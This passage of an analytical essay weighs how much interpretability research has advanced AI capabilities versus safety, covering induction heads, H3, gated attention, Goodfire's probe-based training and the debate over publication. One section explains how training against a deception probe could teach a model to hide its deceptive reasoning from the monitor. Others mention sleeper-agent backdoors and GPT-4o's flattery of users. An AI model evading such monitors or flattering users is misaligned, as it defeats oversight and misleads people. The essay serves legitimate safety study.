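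Wang and colleagues also describe a mistake of their own. They seemed to find a trade-off between two safety benchmarks when they compared seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Correlations also depended on the scoring rule. A test of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in other AI agents had a correlation of 0.71 with one of the exams if the score counted both safe and unsafe cases, and 0.16 if it counted only the safe ones.

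*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for projects whose measured correlation with Ren and colleagues' capabilities component is below a fixed threshold, even though it concedes that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable". But only benchmarks have such correlations. The fund could look up the correlation of the benchmark that a project hopes to improve, but that would not show what else the project might make possible. It could run the before-and-after test on the finished method, but by then it would have paid for the research. A regulator who used the same test to decide what researchers may publish would be in time to stop the paper, but would still have to choose the models, the benchmarks and the scoring rule, and each choice could change the result.

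## How do interpretability findings make AI systems more capable?

Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study, and the evidence on it comes from individual cases. In some, a finding about how models work influenced the design of a new network. In others, researchers looked inside a model to understand a fault. In early 2026, one company began using what it can read inside a model as a signal for training it. Interpretability deserves much more credit in some of these cases than in others.

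### Attention and induction heads

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its central operation, attention, lets it use earlier tokens to predict the next one. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It gives each earlier token a score *s* by comparing that token's key with the current token's query. A function called softmax turns each score into a weight by dividing e^*s* by the sum of e^*s* over all the tokens, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. An attention head is one unit that does this, and a large model has many in every layer.

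Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of attention heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. For example, if a text mentions Mara Voss and the model reads "Mara" again some pages later, these heads help it predict "Voss".

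1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so "Voss" now carries a record that "Mara" came before it.
2. At the second "Mara", a head in a later layer looks for a token with such a record, finds "Voss" and gives it a large weight. This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "Voss" into its output, which makes the model more likely to predict "Voss" next.

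This works for any pair of tokens, including names that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic suspected that a looser version, which also matches similar tokens, accounts for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it, and it lets users teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt.

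*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports on 34 transformers that were followed through training, with individual attention heads switched off more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. The paper describes the evidence that these heads cause in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on somewhat larger models that had to learn an artificial sequence. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

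Olsson and colleagues did this work for safety reasons. In-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long text, and they hoped reverse-engineering models would help with such problems. They did not propose a better model, but within ten months other researchers had used their theory to design one.

### H3

Those researchers were working on state space models, which avoid attention's comparisons by keeping a memory of fixed size. At token *i*, the model updates its memory *x* from the input *u* and computes an output *y*:

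*x_i* = A*x_(i−1)* + B*u_i*, and *y_i* = C*x_i* + D*u_i*

A, B, C and D are matrices that the model learns. The amount of computation grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) gave small models two artificial tests of recall. They chose recall because Olsson and colleagues had argued that this ability explains most in-context learning. In the induction head test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the associative recall test, it reads pairs of keys and values followed by one of the keys, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and has to answer with the matching value, here 2.

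| Two-layer model | Induction head test (%) | Associative recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models could not remember the token that came after a particular event or compare tokens across the sequence, so they designed the H3 layer to do both. One part of the layer shifts its memory by one place at every token, from [a, b, c] to [0, a, b], and so keeps a record of what came just before. Another part can hold a token for the rest of the sequence. The layer compares tokens through multiplications between the parts. In the example, the 2 enters the long-term memory because the token before it was "a", and the layer releases it when "a" comes up again. An induction head also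 relies on recording each token's predecessor, so the influence is visible in the mechanism as well as in the choice of tests.

The design also worked on real text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual next token. With about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the earlier state space models. A hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers scored 19.6, beating the transformer. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated up to 2.4 times as much text per second as a transformer.

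Not all of this came from interpretability. The hybrid was fast because state space models do not have to look back over the whole text, which was already true before induction heads were discovered. And when Fu and colleagues gave Gated State Spaces the same two attention layers, it reached a perplexity of 19.8, although it had nearly failed the induction head test. So once a model has a little attention, a layer that can also do recall seems to improve perplexity by only about 0.2 points.

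### Hyena, and a test that was too easy

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 with the Hyena layer, which alternates between long convolutions and gating. In a convolution, each output is a weighted sum of earlier inputs, with weights that depend only on how far back each input is. Gating multiplies the result by numbers computed from the text. The researchers guided their design with recall tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", which they made harder by enlarging the vocabulary. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less training compute. The layer ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on texts of 64,000.

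The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 and Hyena as the first real example of interpretability findings making AI systems more capable, a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It quotes Hyena's acknowledgements, which thank interpretability researchers and say the paper "would not have been possible" without their work. One reply was that no advance of this kind had lasted as models grew.

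Hyena's lead author soon helped find a serious weakness in it. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed attention models on real text. They traced 82 percent of the gap to the 6.4 percent of tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

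H3 and Hyena had passed the recall tests because the tests were too easy. Each sequence had one question, always in the same place, and the tests used few different tokens. In real text, a model may have to recall several things at once, from 9 tokens back in one case and 400 in another. This is hard for a convolution, since its weights are fixed for each distance. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a test with many questions at varying distances. After "A 4 B 3 C 6", a model might have to give the numbers that followed C, then A, then B. Up to this point, they had sorted prediction errors and done mathematical analysis, but had not looked inside trained models.

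They also point out that research on associative recall, the ability these tests measure, goes back to the 1960s. Olsson and colleagues added a reason for designers to think it mattered so much for language.

### BASED, and what became of these designs

The harder test shaped the next design, BASED, which Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. They proved that a model with a running memory can answer all the test's questions only if that memory grows in proportion to the text, so a small fixed memory has to lose some information. BASED is designed to make the most of a limited memory. It uses exact attention on a short window of recent tokens, often just 64, and linear attention for everything further back. Linear attention replaces softmax with a simpler function, so the model can add up information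 from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size.

The table compares three models with about 1.3 billion parameters. The recall tasks require a model to extract facts from documents (FDA and SWDE) or answer questions about a passage (SQuAD). Mamba is a state space model from 2023 that selects what to keep in memory based on the text it processes.

| Model | Tokens generated per millisecond | Perplexity | FDA | SWDE | SQuAD |
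|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.99 | 7.26 | 73.2 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| BASED | 24.28 | 7.43 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| Mamba | 25.69 | 7.48 | 12.9 | 25.9 | 28.2 |

BASED generated text 24 times as fast as the transformer and beat Mamba by an average of 6.2 points on the recall tasks, but its score on FDA was a third of the transformer's. In a comparison of smaller models, with about 360 million parameters, H3 scored 0.6 on FDA and the transformer scored 58.0.

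None of H3, Hyena and BASED replaced attention in large models. Hybrids caught on instead, with some attention layers for recall and layers that need less compute for the rest. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, cited in *HydraHead* (2026), combines attention with Mamba, and IBM's Granite 4.0 is also a hybrid. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined the internals of hybrids and found that linear attention layers help determine what information to retrieve, and ordinary attention layers retrieve it.

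Induction heads played some part in this, though it is hard to say how large. *Mamba* (2023) used the induction head task as one of its tests. A small model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task perfectly on sequences of up to about a million. But such a test mainly confirms that a design works, and researchers had built hybrids of attention and state space layers before H3.

### Attention sinks and gated attention

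Softmax makes an attention head's weights add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. If five tokens all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 20 percent and the head outputs a useless blend of their values. But if the first token has a score of 5 and the others stay at 0, the first token gets 97 percent of the weight. If that token's value contains little information, the head then has almost no effect.

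Transformers learn to direct attention to uninformative tokens on a large scale. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Xiao and colleagues with identifying this phenomenon in 2023 and naming it the attention sink. The same year, Darcet and colleagues found it in image models too. Sun and colleagues connected sinks to extremely large numbers inside the model in 2024, and Gu and colleagues traced sinks to softmax's requirement that the attention weights add up to 1.

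Qiu and colleagues, most of them on the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, largely removed the sink by multiplying the output of each head by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. The gate can suppress a head's output when it isn't useful, so the head's attention no longer has to go to the first token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Scores also rose on two common benchmarks, from 58.8 to 60.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.9 to 55.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gates added less than 2 percent to the running time.

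Gated models were also easier to train. A 48-layer model without gates broke down at a high learning rate, where each training step changes the weights by a large amount. The gated version trained normally at that rate and did slightly better than at a lower one. The largest difference appeared when Qiu and colleagues extended smaller models, trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, to handle 128,000. The gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary one.

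Qiu and colleagues developed their design before they connected it to attention sinks. Many successful networks contain gates, but nobody had isolated what the gates contribute, so they set out to study this. In one existing design, they found that much of the benefit remained after they removed everything but the gate. They then compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention, picked the best one, and analysed why it worked. They noticed that its gates were mostly near zero, guessed that this would reduce attention sinks, and tested that guess.

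Their own comparisons suggest that the sink explains only part of the improvement.

| Gate in the 15-billion-parameter model | Attention on the first token | Largest internal values (average) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On each head's output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

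When the gate could close at most halfway, the attention sink hardly changed, but the model still got almost half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part to the gate sitting between two linear steps, which lets the layer compute functions it otherwise couldn't.

An earlier paper, *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to starting from the diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues name it as their nearest predecessor, and its subtitle includes the phrase "helping attention heads do nothing". Its purpose was to remove extreme internal values, which make it difficult to store a model's numbers with fewer digits. Gating also worked in the older and smaller kinds of model used in that paper.

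Whether any of this is interpretability depends on how broadly one uses the word. Potts (2025), who works in the field, uses it broadly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He counts the informal study of attention sinks as interpretability and credits it with fundamental improvements, just as he credits work on induction heads with leading to H3 and BASED. His clearest example of researchers diagnosing a problem before fixing it is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for seeing which parts of an image a network responds to and used it to find a network that set a new record in image recognition.

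### Goodfire's intentional design

In the cases so far, people learned something about models and then built better ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability tools during training itself, a plan it set out in February 2026 and calls intentional design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again without seeing what the model learns from each example.

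For example, a model trained on many texts that solve maths problems in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, can show which features each text would strengthen. A developer could then train the model to do the maths without the pirate voice. Goodfire warns that deleting the pirate part of each update fails because the model learns the voice another way, so the company looks for methods that do not work against gradient descent.

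The plan is meant to help alignment. For example, a language model could read what each training example is about to teach and reject whatever conflicts with written principles. The plan is also meant to make training more efficient, and Goodfire expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from it. If Goodfire is right, one of the more ambitious proposals for aligning AI could count as Restricted Research under the draft agreement, even though the company writes that it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence.

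The proof of concept deals with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate one thing, such as whether a claim is false. To train the probes, they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check answers to some 20,000 questions with the help of web search. Then they trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in four steps:

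1. Gemma writes a long answer. One probe marks the factual claims, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. When that chance is high, Gemma gets the claim back in a separate conversation and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A further probe grades the retraction or correction. Gemma's original version also judges whether the text is readable and on topic, and the reward is the product of these scores.
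4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high rewards more likely.

This can work because a model's internal activity sometimes contains better information than its answers. Prasad and colleagues succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often when they used their probes to pick the best of 256 attempted corrections than when they asked Gemma to grade the attempts.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it made Gemma more careful afterwards, which accounted for 35 points of the reduction. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and the remaining 10 came from Gemma hallucinating less on its own. With the same monitor attached, the untrained model hallucinated roughly 31 percent less, so a good part of the 58 percent reduction comes from monitoring rather than from training on the probes. Gemini checked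 the results with much the same procedure that had produced the training labels, although the researchers audited its judgements by hand.

The training did not make Gemma more capable in general. Its score went from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, from 72.3 to 73.0 on GSM8K, and from 26.3 to 27.3 on the science exam GPQA. Gemma also made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not just become vaguer. A before-and-after test would therefore show no capability externality.

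But that test would miss the use of probes as graders, which may be the most useful part for a company. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, and many valuable tasks have no such check. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that the same grading by Gemini would have cost about $344,000, some 90 times as much. They hope to use the method to reduce flattery and to make code and reasoning less wordy. If probes can grade other hard-to-check tasks well, capability researchers will want them too.

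### Does training on a probe ruin the probe?

The main objection to Goodfire's programme comes from safety researchers. Suppose a developer has a probe that detects deceptive reasoning and penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving, or by representing the deception in a form that the probe doesn't recognise. Gradient descent will favour whichever is easier to reach. In the second case, the model still deceives people, but the probe can no longer detect it. Some critics regard this kind of training as the one thing a developer must never do, because it weakens the ability to interpret the model at all.

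Goodfire accepts that simple versions have this problem. To address it in the hallucination work, Goodfire ran the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text written by the model in training, and the probe measures the copy's internal activity, so the model in training can't fool the probe by changing its own internals. It can still learn to write text that misleads the probe, but Goodfire reports that the approach kept working through billions of tokens of training.

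The company also says that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probes that detect hallucinations never supplied a reward. The model was under direct pressure to evade only the probes that grade corrections. Prasad and colleagues tested those separately and found that they chose corrections about equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen one. But this result comes from a single training run, and the researchers think it plausible that a model would learn to evade the probes with further training.

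Hallucination may also be an easy case, because Gemma gains nothing from hiding that it is unsure of a date, while a model with its own goals would gain a lot from hiding them.

Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and keeping another for testing, so that developers still have independent tests. This would suit both purposes, because tools used in training have to be efficient, while tests before release can be slow and thorough. But Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools all rest on similar assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent two sets could be. It describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

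Choosing which parts of an update to keep is different from penalising a bad thought, so it might avoid the problem in the pirate example. Critics answer that this would work only if people could identify every part correctly. As long as they can't, whatever they are trying to keep out can enter through the parts they don't understand. One alignment researcher has argued that rewards tied to internal states don't necessarily fail. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, for example, and they don't usually learn to switch it off. Nobody has yet worked out a theory of when such rewards stay reliable.

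### The gains that surveys now credit to interpretability

By 2026, there was enough research on using interpretability to improve models to warrant surveys of it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 200 papers and sorts the applications into alignment, capability and efficiency. The capability gains are in handling several languages, managing a model's knowledge, and logic and reasoning. The efficiency gains include cheaper training.

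In most of these methods, researchers first locate the heads, neurons or features responsible for a behaviour, for example by switching them off and watching what changes. Then they steer the model by strengthening or weakening those parts, retraining only them, or adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. The same methods serve all three purposes. A technique for finding the neurons behind a harmful answer can also find the ones behind a wrong answer in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues welcome this, arguing that scaling up models is running into bottlenecks and that further progress will have to come from improving their internal workings.

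*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reviews research on models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Several of the studies suggest that a model already has much of what it needs to do this after pre-training, including internal directions for going back and correcting a mistake, and that reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use these abilities. In one study, researchers got a model to reason by training only a tiny add-on to each layer. Findings like these could make reasoning models cheaper to train. But most of the work in the survey explains what existing training methods do, and Hu and colleagues list applied interpretability among the field's unmet needs.

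## How much has interpretability advanced capabilities so far?

People noticed H3, gated attention and Goodfire's training method because someone could trace a better model to an insight about how models work. Most interpretability findings lead to no such improvement, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how much the whole field has sped up AI. Researchers have tried to measure the field's effect more systematically by counting citations, surveying people who build language systems, and testing interpretability methods against ordinary ones.

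### What citations and a survey suggest

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), along with the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. It defined interpretability and analysis research very broadly, as any work that tries to understand more deeply how language systems behave or work inside. Its count therefore includes benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs, which tests models for social stereotypes but doesn't explain how they work inside.

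Interpretability papers are well cited. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year, and most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field. But researchers cited the influential papers mostly as background, and less often because they had used the methods.

Mosbach and colleagues then looked at the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability. According to Semantic Scholar, a search engine that automatically labels some citations as highly influential, interpretability work had strongly influenced 22 of them. They concluded that the leading papers mention interpretability findings but are probably not driven by them. The influence was more practical among less famous papers. The researchers read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that the ten most cited interpretability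 papers had strongly influenced, and more than a third proposed a new method. Bias and reasoning were common subjects, while pre-training and network design, which tend to yield the largest savings in compute, were less common.

They also surveyed 138 people, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but few thought progress would have been impossible. Among those outside the field, 60 percent said it had given them research ideas. Respondents thought it benefited the engineering of large language models least, and 31 percent thought it was not important for that work. People who read a lot of interpretability research, or did it themselves, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. This may be because they know the average paper, while others read mainly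 the best ones.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes the impact this study found as "predominantly conceptual", meaning that most citations do not credit interpretability with a change to training, network design or evaluation. Mosbach is one of the paper's co-authors, so this is not a hostile reading.

The study could easily have missed the kind of work behind H3, because it did not start from the big machine learning conferences or from the blogs and forums where much mechanistic interpretability work appears. It also can't detect uses of a finding that frontier developers never publish.

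### Interpretability methods against ordinary ones

Steering a model through its internals could be useful for both safety and products. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared it with the usual ways of controlling a model. They used each method to make one of Google's Gemma 2 models work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions, and repeated this for 500 concepts. Another AI model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

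They also tested whether the methods could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: tell the model what to do | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT: train a small edit to the model's internal activity | 0.741 | not tested |
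| LoRA: train a small add-on to the weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1: learn one internal direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means: average activity with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting the model worked best, and its lead grew with model size. It scored about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while sparse autoencoders stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17. Sparse autoencoders also did worse at detection than counting words did.

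However, the ranking depends partly on what counts as interpretability. Wu and colleagues list LoReFT, the runner-up, among the ordinary fine-tuning methods, but Orgad and colleagues say interpretability findings inspired the approach behind it.

Sparse autoencoders may also deserve a better score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor feature labels were partly to blame. When they used labelled examples to choose the features, detection rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA but fell short of prompting. They tested only the 50 best matches on each site, after dropping features that seemed unlikely to steer well, so this result applies to the best features, not typical ones.

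A company that wanted to change its model's behavior in 2025 thus had little reason to use interpretability. The same is partly true of a safety team. Prompting works because developers train models to follow instructions, but safety researchers worry most about a model that only pretends to follow them, a case *AxBench* does not test.

### Have the gains lasted?

In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before H3, but that as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or survived scaling. He pointed to the "bitter lesson" that simple methods with more compute usually overtake clever designs based on human insight. The lasting additions to neural networks mentioned in the thread were attention, connections that let information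 skip a layer, layer norm (which keeps internal values in a steady range), and better positional encodings (which give a transformer the position of each token).

Potts, who also co-wrote *AxBench*, thinks such scepticism is unfair. Besides induction heads and attention sinks, his list of improvements includes "register" tokens, which helped image transformers, and positional encodings. He says researchers studied how transformers represent position, found the limits of the original scheme, and devised better ones that helped make today's very long context windows possible.

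Positional encodings are on both lists, and Chan and Potts disagree more about what counts as interpretability than about what happened. Potts includes informal analysis, and writes that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If all such analysis is interpretability, interpretability has contributed to every major advance almost by definition. Potts's list shrinks to induction heads and a few others if the term covers only work that identifies the computations inside a model. This narrower definition is more useful for judging a publication ban, because capability researchers would keep studying their own models informally whatever safety researchers published.

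Chan had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, but in March 2024, after reading the paper on Mamba, he wrote that this argument now seemed substantially weaker. Nvidia has since put Mamba layers into a large model, so at least one design linked to induction heads has lasted. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced how Mamba selects what to remember, but Chan gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, since studying models on toy tasks was not a new idea and the Mamba researchers did not use the tests from Olsson and colleagues. His view seems closer to the evidence, because research on recall tests is decades older than induction heads.

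A commenter on the forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy* went further, doubting that anyone had used interpretability to make a major capabilities advance that would not have happened otherwise. The commenter also warned against judging a technique by the paper that introduces it. For example, H3 passed its own recall tests but then did badly on harder ones.

### What safety has gained

Whether these capability gains are worth accepting depends on what interpretability has done for safety. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story to offer, and he calls this the hardest criticism to answer. His example was an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through "free-form analysis", and fixed it with better post-training and a better system prompt (a developer's standing instructions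 to a model). As far as the public knows, nobody used a mechanistic finding.

But Potts counts free-form analysis as interpretability when it improves a model's capabilities but not when it fixes a safety problem. If he counted it in both cases, he would have a safety success, and if he counted it in neither, he would have fewer capability successes. Either approach would allow a fair comparison.

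More recent evidence is somewhat better for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what mechanistic interpretability can do for AI safety. Perhaps the clearest success is in detecting "sleeper agents", models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Standard behavioural tests can miss the hidden behaviour, but researchers have detected it from the models' internal activity. Orgad and colleagues note that Anthropic has also used interpretability in practice, examining internal activity during its 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

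Other results are mixed. Steering can make a model less sycophantic or more honest and can prevent some jailbreaks, but it often works less well on inputs unlike those used to develop it. Early methods for editing facts inside a model damaged its general abilities, and newer ones do much less damage. Some researchers have built AI agents that investigate other models, but these agents haven't clearly done better with current tools for reading a model's internals than when they could only ask it questions and study the answers. Compute is another obstacle, since training one of the more detailed analysis tools for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. Barez and colleagues consider such training intractable for frontier models.

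They also warn that a partial analysis can create false confidence. A team that finds no sign of deception in the parts it examined may conclude that the model is honest, even though the deceptive part is elsewhere. Overall, they think mechanistic interpretability should be one of several layers of defence, but they expect it to remain indispensable in the near term for finding failures that behavioural tests miss.

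Interpretability has therefore helped safety mainly by detecting things, and has advanced capabilities mainly through network design. Both contributions are real but modest. They share no common unit, so nobody can calculate a ratio, but neither record is good enough to settle the argument.

### Would better interpretability be more dangerous?

Interpretability's modest contributions to both safety and capabilities fit the tech-tree argument, since researchers who understand little about models can't do much for either. Another forum post, *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, points out that models people don't understand are both harder to improve and riskier to rely on. In the 2023 debate about publishing, Chan and his co-author also thought it likely that interpretability's usefulness for safety and for capabilities rise in proportion. If so, the field's lack of harm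 so far is no reason to expect it to stay harmless as it becomes more useful for safety.

One contributor to that debate proposed a threshold for when interpretability would be good enough for alignment. Researchers would have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Anyone who could do that would know what each part of a model is for and could look for deception directly. They could probably also build far more efficient models. The contributor argued that people had found today's designs largely through guesswork, and he or she saw little sign that these designs were near the best possible with the available chips and data.

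The field is a long way from this. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain small networks trained only to combine elements of a mathematical group. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete in 2025. GPT-2, by comparison, writes about any subject, and its largest version has about 1.5 billion weights.

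However, the threshold may be too demanding, because safety researchers can use tools that explain very little. *AxBench* found that linear probes are among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering a model with it. A monitor built on such a probe could catch a model planning something harmful without giving anyone a better way to build models. Safety and capabilities uses are not fully separate, since Goodfire found a way to use probes as graders in training, but the probe example is evidence against the idea that a tool's usefulness for safety is strictly proportional to its usefulness for capabilities.

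Commenters under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* disagreed about whether capability or alignment research would gain more from a general insight. One argued that capability research will exploit the insight first because it is easier and has more people, and wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values, where findings would more likely be used for alignment. Another replied that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add very little, while a single workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable because there are so few. The answer depends on how close capability researchers are to running out of good ideas, and nobody in the thread had data on that.

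The field's own priorities could also lead it to contribute more to capabilities. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by what it lets people do, including improving performance as well as safety. One opportunity they list is network design, where interpretability could narrow the range of changes worth trying and so save labour and compute. If researchers take this advice, they will look for capability gains that used to be by-products.

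### Rare results with large effects

Even if the average interpretability finding does almost nothing for capabilities, one exceptional finding could outweigh all the others. Algorithmic progress seems to work this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the reconstructed efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to two innovations. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer. The other was a better division of compute between model size and training data. On this scale, if the total gain were 10,000-fold, those two innovations would account for a factor of about 3,300 and everything else together for a factor of 3.

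Because few advances last, Chan concluded that each harmless case is only weak evidence that the next will be harmless, and that a single interpretability finding that did last could have a very large effect.

A run of harmless interpretability findings proves little about the risk of publishing more, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one finding in 200 brings powerful AI six months closer and the rest have no effect. On average, each finding then brings it about a day closer, but the chance that 100 in a row are harmless is 0.995^100, or 61 percent. Mosbach and colleagues started with 477 interpretability papers from ACL and EMNLP. At this rate, the chance that all 477 would be harmless is 9 percent. The calculation assumes that the risk per finding stays the same, but it would rise if the field became more powerful.

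This weakens the most natural defence of open interpretability research, which is that it has done no great harm so far, but it isn't a strong argument for secrecy either. The safety benefits could also come from a few rare results, in which case a weak safety record would be equally poor evidence about the future. The same reasoning applies to any basic research on neural networks. Neither of the two innovations behind the 88 percent came from reverse-engineering a model, and many people were already looking for both kinds of improvement.

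Recognising an exceptional result in time is the harder problem. The same analysis found that the benefit of the two big innovations grows as developers use more compute. A reviewer who tested a new finding on a small model could therefore measure hardly any gain from an idea that would greatly improve a large one.

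## What would safety research lose if it could not be published?

A reviewer who cannot tell which findings will turn out to be exceptional may hold back many ordinary ones. How much safety research would lose from that caution depends on what publication does for it. No one has tested this in AI safety, but people in the field have argued for years about how publication affects research, and economists have measured what happened in other sciences when researchers lost or gained access to each other's work.

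Even people who favour some secrecy accept that it has drawbacks. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, asked interpretability researchers to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance capabilities. He acknowledged that this would impede research. He also guessed that the field was not yet close to that point, and thought that closing it would hinder its growth, which he considered important.

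### Tools and corrections

A commenter under Soares's post argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they think of interpretability as theory. Interpretability researchers also write software for examining and steering models. A small closed group could perhaps find one great insight that solves the problem, but software gets better because people use it. The commenter's example was PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, which became powerful because thousands of people contributed code, complained, fixed a line of documentation or rewrote whole parts. The commenter wanted an interpretability package that everyone who uses PyTorch would also use.

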